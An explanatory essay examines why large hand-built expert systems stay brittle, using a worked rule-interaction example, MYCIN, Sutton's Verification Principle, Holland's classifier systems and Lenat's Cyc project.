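# Why large expert systems stay brittle, and whether their size is limited to what people can monitor

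## What an expert system is and how its rules interact

An expert system is a program that does a specialist's task, such as diagnosing an infection or working out which parts a computer needs, by applying rules and facts that people have collected from experts. *Rules for Knowledge Representation*, lecture slides from the University of Hamburg, dates the main wave of development to about 1970 to 1985.

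Every program contains knowledge of some kind, but an expert system stores its rules and facts in a *knowledge base*, separate from the program that draws conclusions from them. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains the difference using a payroll program. Its programmers have built tax law into the procedures that compute pay, so it can't give tax advice without being recoded. If the same law were stored as separate, readable statements, the program could also work out how two more deductions would change the tax. A *knowledge engineer* turns what the expert knows into rules and maintains them.

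Some of these systems made money for their owners, including XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. But they also had a reputation for breaking easily and becoming hard to manage as they grew. In 2001 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that systems whose knowledge people must check will always be brittle, and no larger than people can monitor and understand. Others blamed missing common sense, poor structure or the way experts state what they know. The dispute is largely about what happens when many hand-written rules act together, which even a very small system can show.

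### Match, choose, act

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide a rule-based system into rules, a data base and an interpreter. A rule is an IF-THEN statement. The data base, which many writers call working memory, holds the facts of the current case. In MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing and treating infections, a fact might be that a particular organism is *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.8. The interpreter is the program that applies the rules to the facts.

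The system runs its rules in a repeating loop. It compares the IF part of each rule with working memory to find the rules whose conditions hold. It then picks one of them and carries out its THEN part, which usually adds, changes or removes a fact. If no rule matches, the system halts, as UT Austin's *Production System (OPS-5)* describes for OPS5, the language in which XCON's rules were written. A rule can affect another only by changing working memory, not by calling it by name, and that change may trigger any rule in the system.

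Often several rules match at once. The University of Hamburg's slides give the case of a chemical spill: one rule prescribes treatment A for sulfuric acid, another prescribes treatment B for any acid, and a spill of sulfuric acid satisfies both. Engineers call the choice between them *conflict resolution*. Davis and King list five ways to make it:

- take the rule that stands highest in a fixed list;
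- take the rule that matches the highest-ranked facts;
- take the most specific rule (here, the one for sulfuric acid);
- follow a separate network that records which rules take precedence over which;
- take the rule that acted most recently, or the one that uses the newest facts.

OPS5 favoured rules that matched the newest facts. It also applied a rule only once to any particular set of facts, which prevents loops, according to UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution*. MYCIN largely avoided choosing between rules, because it worked backwards from a question to the rules that could help answer it and generally applied them all.

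Tie-breakers can also leave more than one candidate. The manual for LispWorks, a programming system, does not specify which of them will then act in its rule engine. According to the Hamburg slides, nobody can completely control the order of execution in a rule system, and users are expected not to think about individual steps.

### The promise of modularity

A large part of the appeal of rule systems was that builders didn't have to think about individual steps. Davis and King call a program highly modular if a builder can add, delete or replace any unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units". They thought pure rule systems came close to this. Because rules don't call one another, a builder can add one without making edits elsewhere. Many rule systems also still behave sensibly after several rules are removed, whereas a conventional program will usually fail if it loses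 a procedure. *Production Systems Are Modular*, a Poplog textbook chapter, describes rules as "independent, self-contained chunks of knowledge".

This meant that experts did not have to program. In the chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's builders recall assuming at first that experts could add rules without reading the existing ones, an assumption they later had to qualify.

Davis and King anticipated this difficulty. Rules are modular because they interact only through working memory, but Davis and King say this restriction is also the main reason a rule system's behaviour is hard to analyse. Even for a simple task, a reader who goes through all the rules may not be able to tell what the system will do.

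### Six parts for five slots

Suppose a firm sells a computer in a cabinet with five slots. One power supply comes with the cabinet and takes up no slot. Three rules configure each order:

- **Rule A:** IF a disk has no place and a slot is free, THEN put the disk in the lowest-numbered free slot.
- **Rule B:** IF the order has more than three disks, THEN add a second power supply.
- **Rule C:** IF a power supply has no place and a slot is free, THEN put it in the lowest-numbered free slot.

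These work. For an order of four disks, A fills slots 1 to 4, B adds a power supply and C puts it in slot 5. Later the firm begins to sell tape drives, which fit only at the end of the cabinet, and the knowledge engineer adds a rule:

- **Rule D:** IF the order has a tape drive and slot 5 is free, THEN reserve slot 5 for the tape drive.

The engineer tests an order of three disks and a tape drive, and the system handles both this and the old order of four disks correctly. Then a customer orders four disks and a tape drive. If the interpreter always applies the first matching rule in the list, we can compare two lists that differ only in the order of rules C and D.

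| Cycle | List: A, B, C, D | List: A, B, D, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A puts the disks in slots 1–4 | A puts the disks in slots 1–4 |
| 5 | B adds a power supply | B adds a power supply |
| 6 | C puts the power supply in slot 5 | D reserves slot 5 for the tape drive |
| 7 | No rule matches; the system halts | No rule matches; the system halts |
| Left over | The tape drive | The second power supply |

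With one list the customer gets no tape drive, and with the other they get four disks and too little power. Neither run produces an error message, because the interpreter halts whenever no rule matches, which is also how every successful order ends. If the interpreter preferred rules that match the newest facts, it would pick C at cycle 6, since B has just added the power supply. If D and then C act before all the disks are in, a disk is left over instead.

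Anyone who counts the parts can see that four disks, a tape drive and a second power supply make six, so the order needs another cabinet. None of the rules is wrong, but none of them counts the parts. C and D compete only because A has already filled four slots and B has added a part that the customer never ordered. (XCON had a rule much like B, which found a power supply of the right voltage and added it to the order.) This is a *rule interaction*, an effect that several rules produce together and that none of them shows when read alone. This interaction requires all four rules, and a knowledge base of 1,000 rules contains about 41 billion sets of four. Nearly all of those sets are surely harmless, but there are too many for anyone to read through to find the ones that aren't.

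Adding a Rule E, which supplies a second cabinet whenever a part has no place and no slot is free, helps only if D acts before C. If C has already taken slot 5, the tape drive still has nowhere to go after the new cabinet arrives, because D refers only to slot 5. Unless someone rewrites D, its success depends on its position in the list, which is not stated in D. Davis and King call this kind of hidden dependence *implicit context*. Bobrow and colleagues report a similar problem at Digital, where correcting an error in XCON might mean redesigning a set of rules because of how they interacted with earlier ones.

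### Rules that only draw conclusions

The slots may cause the problem, since rules A, C and D carry out actions and each action uses something up. Rules that only draw conclusions may be safe.

Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1986 conference paper that went online much later, distinguish two properties that earlier writers had treated as one. Rules have *syntactic* modularity if one can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and *semantic* modularity if doing so does not affect whether the others are true. Some rules have both, such as the rule that parallel lines do not intersect, since nothing added later can make it false.

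Most expert knowledge is less certain than geometry, however. MYCIN attached to each rule a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence E should change one's belief in a hypothesis H. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that this change may depend on what one already knows. Call that prior information e. The factor ought then to be CF(H, E, e), but MYCIN's had no place for e. Its use therefore assumed that

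CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

for every e, where ∅ means that one knows nothing else yet.

They show how easily this fails with three urns, one holding equal numbers of black and white balls, one only white balls and one only black. Someone hands you an urn at random, and you draw balls, putting each one back. Consider the rule "IF the ball is black, THEN this is the mixed urn". On the first draw, the probability of a black ball is 1/2 if the urn is mixed and also 1/2 if it is not (the average of 0 and 1), so a black ball is no evidence either way and the certainty factor is 0. Now suppose you drew a white ball before the black one. The white ball rules out the all-black urn and the black ball rules out the all-white one, so the urn must be mixed and the certainty factor is 1. The rule's certainty factor depends on the earlier draws, so no single number can be right in both cases.

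In general, the assumption holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when H is true and when H is false. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that real domains seldom meet this condition, and that it breaks down when there are more than two rival hypotheses, as there usually are for a doctor. Their argument shows that the numbers cannot all be right, but it does not measure how much this worsened MYCIN's advice.

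The experience of MYCIN's builders fits the analysis. Some experts found it hard to assign a certainty factor to a new rule until they had seen the existing rules on the same subject. Sometimes they also needed to understand how the program would use the rule.

### Two senses of "brittle"

People call an expert system brittle when it fails badly, often without warning, but they use the word for two situations. The first is when the system meets a case that its builders did not foresee. Bobrow and colleagues observe that the rules in a typical expert system often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they express. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases without any model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it had no other way to reason about cases that the links did not cover.

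In the other situation, the cases stay the same and somebody changes the rules. Davis and King describe a small program that adds single-digit numbers with five rules. If the last rule is moved to the front, the program does not add at all. They also quote a researcher named Moran, whose own program had rules that triggered one another by leaving tags in working memory: "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track".

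The order for four disks and a tape drive involves both problems. Nobody foresaw the combination, and with D above C, the new rule also leaves the customer without a power supply that the old rules would have installed. The two problems are still worth distinguishing because fixing one can make the other worse. Adding rules covers more cases but also creates more ways for the rules to interact.

### What "checking" can mean

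*Consistency checking* looks for faults in the knowledge base without running any cases. A checker can search for two rules that draw opposite conclusions from the same conditions, or for a rule that a more general one makes redundant. MYCIN's builders valued such checks because they can catch a problem long before a test case would reveal it. But a checker this simple would pass Rules C and D, which have no conditions or conclusions in common.

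*Validation* compares the system's answers with expert judgement or real outcomes on actual cases. MYCIN's builders kept a library of old cases, could rerun many of them overnight, and recorded how each batch of changes had altered the program's advice. Their outline of the procedure confusingly calls these reruns "consistency checking". Validation would expose the fault in the cabinet rules, provided somebody had thought to include an order with four disks and a tape drive.

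Expert-system engineers and Sutton use "verification" differently. The engineers mean consistency checking, which a knowledge base full of falsehoods can pass so long as the falsehoods agree with one another. Sutton means that a system tests its own knowledge against results, with no person judging it. In a companion note, Sutton (2001) gives the example "there is a book on the table", which is easy to write down, but verifying it would involve such things as what one sees and feels on picking the book up. One copy of his argument is titled *Self Verification, The Key to AI*, and *self-verification* is less likely to be confused with the engineers' term. The cabinet program's four rules could pass a consistency check and still leave the disks without power on the first order for four disks and a tape drive. To verify itself, the program would have to find this out from the assembled machine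 and trace the fault back to the rules.

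## Sutton's view: a system must be able to check its own knowledge

Any large body of knowledge will contain mistakes that someone or something has to find. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) asked whether people or the machine should do this. He thought people were doing it because repairing the knowledge by hand was easier than working out how a machine could do so. But he argued that a system dependent on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

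Three days later, in *Verification, The Key to AI*, he developed this into the Verification Principle, which says that a system "can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify" it without help. As long as people have to find the errors and unforeseen interactions, he wrote, nobody will build really large knowledge systems, and the systems people do build will stay brittle, unreliable and "limited in size to what people can monitor and understand themselves". He applied this to expert systems, to robots that carry a map of a building, and to Cyc, Doug Lenat's very large hand-built knowledge base.

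### Chess by advice and chess by search

Sutton's main example is chess. Many early programs, he recalls, contained advice from their programmers about what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There are so many kinds of position that the programmers kept adding advice, and the rules began to interact in unexpected ways. The programs needed constant maintenance and soon lost out to programs that searched ahead through the possible moves.

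A program that searches can choose a move without being told which one to choose. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored each available move by exploring the positions it could lead to. The same search also provided evidence for the score by showing how the move led to a good position.

But Deep Blue checked only its choice of moves. It could not search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions where its search stopped, using a function that people had tuned and that it never tested. Sutton contrasts it with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that assessed and improved its own scoring function. A planning program also needs to know what each action does. Programmers can write this down completely for chess, because the rules determine it, but not for actions such as taking a bagel to Leslie's office (will she be there?) or driving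 to work (how long will it take?). Sutton says that planning programs in 2001 almost always relied on people to enter such knowledge accurately by hand, even though it might be most of what the system contained.

Chess supports the principle less firmly than Sutton suggests. He names none of the advice-based programs and gives no figures for their upkeep, so it is hard to tell how much of their defeat was due to tangled rules and how much to faster computers. Deep Blue also beat Kasparov with a scoring function that it could not check, which its builders evidently maintained well enough by hand.

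### What a test requires

Sutton gives "Birds have wings" as an example of a statement that a knowledge base can store but cannot test. In a note of 14 November, Sutton (2001) explains that builders leave tests out because tests take far more work to write than statements. Anyone can type in "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor", but to test it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, descending them and recognising the lunchroom, and the routines have to cope with doors, a closed stairway and people on the way. The test needs this detail even though a planner can usually ignore it when using the statement.

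A robot that can walk to the lunchroom may still be unable to check whether it has arrived. To do that, it needs a separate routine, which Sutton calls a *verifier*. He thought the robots of the time typically had routines for acting but almost no verifiers. Such a robot might classify something as a doorway and then fail to get through it. Unless a person intervened, the failure would not change how the robot classified the next doorway.

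Sutton's example of an easier test is sitting in a chair. A robot with a visual chair detector depends on people to tell it which things are chairs. If it can also try to sit, and measure how well that went, it can correct the detector itself. This changes the detector's purpose, so Sutton renames it a recogniser of "sittable" things, which would include a low wall but not a chair behind a museum rope. That category may suit a robot that needs a seat, but it would not suit a task that needs actual chairs, such as listing a furniture dealer's stock.

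In March 2000, Sutton had already described a form of knowledge that a machine could test automatically, without a person having to interpret a statement or judge whether it is true. Each statement becomes a prediction that specifies a starting situation, a way of behaving and an event that ends the test. One of Sutton's examples is the belief that a bus home will arrive at the corner within an hour. If you start at noon, you go to the corner, wait until one o'clock and see whether the bus has come.

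Sutton proposed that much of our knowledge, perhaps most of it, consists of such predictions. The contents of an expert system are harder to treat as predictions. "Reserve slot 5 for the tape drive" is an instruction, and a program can judge it only if it also has some definition of a working computer. MYCIN's rules about infections are closer to predictions, but a program could test some of them only by giving patients the wrong treatment.

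### The argument step by step

Sutton did not number his premises. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large knowledge base contains errors, and parts of it go out of date.
2. New statements interact with existing ones, sometimes in ways that nobody foresaw.
3. The resulting faults remain until someone or something notices and corrects them.
4. If the system cannot do this, people must.
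5. People can monitor and understand only so much.
6. So a system that relies on people for its corrections cannot grow beyond what they can monitor and understand.

This argument gives a reason to expect trouble only once a system has grown too large for its engineers to understand. If two engineers understand all 50 rules of a program, they can repair it. The argument therefore doesn't support Sutton's further claim that such systems will always be brittle.

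How much of a system a monitor has to understand depends on how far the interactions between its parts reach. Librarians correct a large catalogue one entry at a time, though nobody understands the whole of it. When a fault appears in one place and can be repaired there, the person repairing it needs to understand only that place. The cabinet with five slots is a harder case because its fault involved four rules, each of which looked right.

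Larger teams and better tools should raise the limit, though perhaps not by much. If all the upkeep comes from errors in single rules, the work grows in proportion to the number of rules, and twice the staff can maintain twice as many. If it comes from interactions between pairs of rules, the work grows faster. A knowledge base of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many rules mean about a hundred times the work, and twice the staff can maintain only about 1.4 times as many rules. Growth does not stop at a fixed size in either case, but with pairs each new rule adds more work than the one before. Better tools would have the same effect as extra staff, unless they also reduced the number of interactions that people had to examine.

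Sutton knew that the builders of large knowledge bases were working on such tools. He replied that having many contributors creates another problem, because they must all use the same terms with the same meanings. The usual remedy is an *ontology*, an organised vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Sutton thought that the cases that did not fit the ontology always seemed to far outnumber those that did, but he gave no count.

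Sutton says that once a robot has routines for acting, one "need only attach" suitable tests to them. But if people have to attach a test to every statement, they are building a second body of knowledge, which he himself says is far more complex than the first. It will also have errors that people have to find. Some tests are also very slow. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Preparation can make checking faster, but someone has to do it first, for example by writing an answer key for a maths problem.

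Sutton's examples suggest in reply that one test can check a great deal of knowledge. A robot can test its chair detector on every chair it meets by trying to sit, and the result of a game is evidence about every move in it. People might then need to write only a few tests. But the system would have to work out which part of its knowledge caused a bad result. When a program loses at chess after 40 moves, the loss alone does not show which move was the mistake.

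### Holland's rules with strengths

John Holland proposed a way to assign credit and blame to IF-THEN rules in a 1986 chapter called "Escaping Brittleness", 15 years before Sutton's notes. Like an expert system, his *learning classifier system* has rules that match the current situation and act on a shared memory. But each rule also has a *strength*, a number that rises if using the rule leads to reward and falls otherwise. Stronger rules are more likely to act. The system also generates new rules by trial and error, partly by recombining existing ones, so it doesn't depend on an expert to supply them (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016).

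Often a rule that obtains a reward could act only because earlier rules had set up its conditions. Holland's method for sharing the credit, the *bucket brigade*, passes part of each rule's gains back to the rules that set it up. Suppose rule X sets up rule Y, Y's action brings a reward of 60, and both rules start with a strength of 100. Whenever a rule acts, it gives a tenth of its strength to whatever set it up.

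| After run | Strength of X | Strength of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 − 10 + 10 = 100 | 100 − 10 + 60 = 150 |
| 2 | 100 − 10 + 15 = 105 | 150 − 15 + 60 = 195 |
| Many | approaches 600 | approaches 600 |

At 600, each rule gives up 60 and receives 60. X ends up as strong as Y, although it never obtains a reward directly.

Holland thought that competition between rules would also make it safer to add new ones. In familiar situations the strong, well-tested rules win, so new rules take effect only when something novel happens. If this works, a builder can extend a system to new cases without changing how it handles old ones, which was difficult with hand-written rules. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, quote a 1986 book by Holland and his colleagues that describes such systems as able to learn without the brittleness of most expert systems.

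In the computer cabinet example, strengths could determine whether the power supply or the tape drive gets the last slot, without an engineer rearranging the list. But both choices are wrong for an order of four disks and a tape drive. The system would have to invent a rule that calls for another cabinet, and somebody would have to report which computers worked.

Researchers later used classifier systems to play poker, control gas pipelines and model the stock market. Forrest and Mitchell write that other forms of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from reward by trial and error, are now more popular for practical decisions. They see Holland's method as a forerunner of the learning techniques that Sutton, one of the field's founders, developed with Andrew Barto.

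### From the size of a system to its ability

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded more broadly from 70 years of AI research that methods exploiting growing computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. This happened in chess and, about 20 years later, in Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later displaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off. He wants researchers to build in only the methods that let a system make discoveries, because the world is endlessly complex.

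In 2001, Sutton said that advice-based chess programs had failed because their rules became too hard to maintain. In 2019 he instead stressed the falling cost of computation and did not mention verification. Both explanations may be correct, but the success of methods that rely on computing power is not evidence about how many rules people can maintain. The two arguments are connected, because a program can benefit from a million extra trials only if it can score them without asking a person each time.

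Sutton returns to human judgement as a bottleneck in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with David Silver, another reinforcement-learning researcher. Silver and Sutton (2025) object to training in which an expert rates a system's proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences, because a system trained this way cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. This limits how good the system can become, whereas the limit Sutton described in 2001 was on how much a system could contain.

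Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts. A language tutor could use exam results, and a recipe assistant could ask someone who had eaten a cake made from its recipe. They also cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system.

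Silver and Sutton suggest that the user and a neural network could write the tests together. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and the network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's satisfaction is then used to correct the network. People would supervise the goal and leave the system to check the rest. Silver and Sutton accept that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene, that the systems may be harder to interpret, and that they are not guaranteed to align perfectly with what users want. People might therefore have less to check but also understand less of it.

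### What Sutton says about language models

Sutton thinks large language models don't satisfy his principle, even though they seem to have escaped the limit he described in 2001. These models learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. They contain far more than any team could read, and nobody entered it rule by rule. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why he thinks they fall short.

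Sutton answered that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. After it says something in a conversation, it gets no feedback about what it should have said. It therefore has no "ground truth", and Sutton argued that without ground truth it cannot have prior knowledge either, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true. In the systems he favours, all knowledge is about the stream of actions, sensations and rewards, so the system can test its knowledge against that stream and keep learning.

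Patel objected that models do predict something, the next word, and that training adjusts them when they are wrong. Sutton replied that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Patel also observed that models working on a maths problem sometimes recognise a mistake and start again. Sutton did not count this as learning from the unexpected, because the model does not change as a result of what happens.

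Sutton made an exception for mathematics. He said that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that working out the consequences of assumptions resembles ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from experience. The exception should probably be wider. Five months earlier, Silver and Sutton had noted that coding systems increasingly learn by running programs and observing the results, which provides a test that doesn't depend on a person's opinion. Sutton's complaint about ground truth applies best to models that only imitate text.

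Sutton makes a separate point about learning after release. When Patel described how much a new employee learns about clients and colleagues, Sutton answered that the world is too big for anyone to put all this into a system in advance. This resembles his complaint about hand-built knowledge bases, except that it concerns training data instead of rules.

Patel asked whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson, since they depend so heavily on computing power. Sutton replied that they also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to replace them, which would make them another example of a losing approach that relies on human knowledge. But he described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history, which need not hold for the next 70.

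## Lenat's view: brittle systems lack common sense

Doug Lenat saw the same failures as Sutton but proposed nearly the opposite solution. He thought expert systems broke because they contained too little knowledge, and that making one robust meant adding a vast amount of everyday knowledge to its specialist rules. On Sutton's account, adding that knowledge would only give people more to check.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had already argued in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that expert systems are brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. He blamed both faults on a lack of knowledge and abilities that practically every person has.

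### Two weeks of tetracycline

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then, because cholera damages the intestines and the resulting loss of fluids can be fatal.

MYCIN's advice about the drug was sound but incomplete. MYCIN had no concept of illness or death, and it did not predict what would happen to a patient during treatment. To detect the danger, it would have had to reason about two processes happening at once. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, McCarthy called the lack of a convenient way to express such knowledge a major unsolved problem.

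He also doubted that IF-THEN rules could represent common sense, because a rule ties a fact to a single use. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one they have heard.

McCarthy left open whether every program needs common sense. When used as intended, MYCIN did as well as experts in bacterial diseases, and a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea too. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. His argument is stronger for systems that act without a person to catch their mistakes.

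### Why a larger base should be easier to extend

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that when people's specialist knowledge fails them, they fall back on general knowledge, and then on analogies with quite different subjects, while an expert system has nothing to fall back on. They proposed to spend a decade entering the missing knowledge by hand, because they believed that programs could not learn much by themselves until they had it.

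One of their examples is a rule for medical diagnosis: IF a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the answer is yes, THEN the patient has x. The rule fails when x is something people lie about. The engineer then adds an exception that lists embarrassing conditions, and somebody has to update the list as attitudes change. The rule looks complete to us because we know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only labels for these things, and it would work the same way if the labels were "F083" and "F002".

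Cyc would instead require the expert to connect each label to something already in the knowledge base. It could then work out exceptions for itself:

1. The expert marks the doctor's question as a kind of querying, which Cyc already connects with communicating and remembering.
2. Cyc looks up what these require. The listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate.
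3. Cyc negates each requirement. The patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to give the true answer or may have misremembered it, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

The article lists six such exceptions, none of which anyone had written for this rule. The example uses a few selected entries, so it doesn't show how often Cyc would find the exceptions that matter. With this method, a mistake in a general statement, such as one about communication, would affect every rule that depended on it, although a single correction would repair them all.

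Lenat and his colleagues also expected a broad knowledge base to make new entries easier to add. Builders of expert systems already saved time by copying a similar entry and editing it. With only a few hundred entries there is often nothing similar to copy, but a close match becomes more likely as the base grows. Someone adding Britannia metal, for instance, could copy the entry for pewter and change what differs. Copying also helps keep the meanings of terms consistent. Later, Cyc was supposed to suggest entries by analogy. If its knowledge base recorded that treating an infection resembles fighting a war, Cyc could take a rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines, propose a medical counterpart and make most of the substitutions itself.

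Lenat and his colleagues planned to start with a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles. A small team would encode 400 articles of different types, and 10 to 50 less specialised staff would then add the rest by copying and editing. The group estimated that the articles would take about 150 person-years. In autumn 1985, an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles once they had encoded a few thousand articles.

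Lenat expected that adding statements would get easier as a system grew, but Sutton's argument implies that it should get harder, because each new statement has more existing ones to interact with.

### Keeping order in a base that nobody can read

Cyc's builders at first put all their assertions into one pool, after making them as independent of context as they could. But common-sense statements are seldom true in every context. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, for example, but this is false during heart surgery (Lenat 1995, in a later article also titled *CYC*). The builders therefore divided the knowledge base into *microtheories*, each of which must be internally consistent but may contradict the others.

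Lenat's example of the noses is enough to show how this works. Consider two microtheories:

| | Lit room | Total darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | There is enough light to see by | There is no light |
| Assertion | People can usually see one another's noses | Nobody can see anything |

Suppose Ann is facing Bob. If both assertions were in one pool, with no record of when each applies, Cyc could conclude that Ann can see Bob's nose and also that she can't. This would be worse than one wrong answer, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. With microtheories, Cyc answers a question within a particular context. It uses the first microtheory and answers yes if Ann and Bob are in an office at noon, but uses the second and answers no if they are in a cellar during a power cut.

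Cyc can also import an assertion from one microtheory into another, but it must add any assumption the two don't share as a condition. In a microtheory that assumes total darkness, the statement about noses becomes "If there is enough light to see by, people can usually see one another's noses". The condition is false there, so the statement causes no contradiction. But this works only if someone has recorded the assumption. If the builder of the first microtheory forgot to record that it assumes light, the statement arrives without its condition and the contradiction returns.

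Microtheories could still save a great deal of checking. A million assertions in one pool form about 500 billion pairs, but splitting them into 1,000 unconnected groups of 1,000 would leave only about 500 million pairs within the groups. The real saving is smaller, because specialised microtheories inherit assertions from general ones.

People also have to find the right microtheory. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 of them, some 50 levels down in the hierarchy. In the critical history *Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu quotes three outside researchers who found that even a trained ontologist could need several minutes to choose the right one.

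Inside a microtheory, most assertions are true only by default. McCarthy had explained in 1984 why this is useful. In mathematical logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but in everyday life it often does. If you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a ride, then change your mind on learning that the car is being repaired. If a system reasons this way, its builders can state that birds fly and later add that penguins don't, without editing the first statement.

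When defaults conflict, Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. For example, it weighs the fact that a penguin is a bird, which suggests it can fly, against the fact that it is a penguin, which suggests it can't. Builders can also add an assertion that one claim is more likely than another. Cyc originally gave every assertion a numerical certainty factor, as MYCIN did with its rules. Lenat explains that builders ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule narrowly beat another, which is unmanageable when dozens of people are inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Ranking two claims directly is easier to understand, though someone still has to notice that they conflict.

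The 1985 plan included consistency checks on the staff's work. Cyc would test entries against constraints, such as that every example of a concept must satisfy its definition, and would advise staff who misused a term. The team also planned some validation. For each article, they would collect questions that Cyc should be able to answer once the article was entered, and they would occasionally repeat old questions to check that it still answered them correctly.

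Such questions help only if somebody thinks to ask them. Early in the project, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue must roughly keep its shape. Some disagreements also needed someone with authority to settle them. A former worker whom Liu quotes remembered that botanists on the staff puzzled over how to represent what they knew, and took the question to Lenat if they could not agree.

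Critics thought that some of Cyc's basic choices were hasty. Its ontology treated a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and so on. Copeland, in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, objects that a company can own the manufacturing rights to a substance, but owning the manufacturing rights to a set makes no sense.

Lenat thought an imperfect ontology mattered little. He recalled a Japanese project that first divided everything into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in one class and small trees in the other. Its builders only had to state twice that trees need water. This answers complaints about untidiness well, but it doesn't answer Copeland's objection that the classification leads to conclusions that make no sense.

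### What forty years of work produced

By 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years. Lenat reported that Cyc had roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms, and had inferred millions more statements from them. By 2021 Cycorp, the company he formed to continue the work, was claiming in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* that Cyc had tens of millions of rules. Liu puts the final totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

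These figures give a rough test of whether additions became easier. The first million assertions took 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. The rate rose by about 50% while the base grew thirtyfold. The comparison may be unfair to Lenat, since many of the later staff worked on reasoning software and customers' projects.

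Liu estimates a larger gain, with the cost per assertion falling from about 5 dollars between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. But Liu's totals imply an average of nearly 7 dollars, more than either figure, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Liu also suggests the later assertions may have been easier to write, because a company's business rules are often already written down.

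The number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge, and Lenat called it a red herring. Cyc represented about 1,000 occupations. One general assertion, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a type of the other, made a million specific ones such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers" unnecessary. Removing redundancy can therefore make a knowledge base smaller without making it less capable. According to the mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Cyc's builders had cut the base to a quarter of its size in this way shortly before Vaughan Pratt came to see it in 1994.

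Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc. He told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning did not live up to its billing. The web page *CYC: Building HAL* similarly describes Cyc as impressive as an experiment, but somewhat unstable and hardly ready to work outside a narrow range. Pratt had prepared a list of questions, but according to the mailing-list post, he and his hosts never really worked through it. His visit is evidence that Cyc fell well short of what its builders had led him to expect, but it produced no score and was a single short session early in Cyc's history.

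The larger disappointment was that Cyc did not begin to learn for itself. Lenat had hoped that a million axioms would be enough for it to start gathering knowledge by reading in the mid-1990s. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was essentially done, and that most of what remained to add belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. Liu finds no sign that it ever learned independently.

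### The case for Cyc

Cyc did find paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to find patients suitable for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the system was meant to return the patients and its reasons for selecting them. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were in its knowledge base before the project.

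If this figure is right, it supports Lenat's central idea, because knowledge entered for no particular purpose supplied most of what a heart clinic needed. But the figure comes from Cyc's own maker, and it measures how much existing knowledge Cyc used, not how often Cyc selected the wrong patients. We would also need to know how well a system built only for the clinic would have done.

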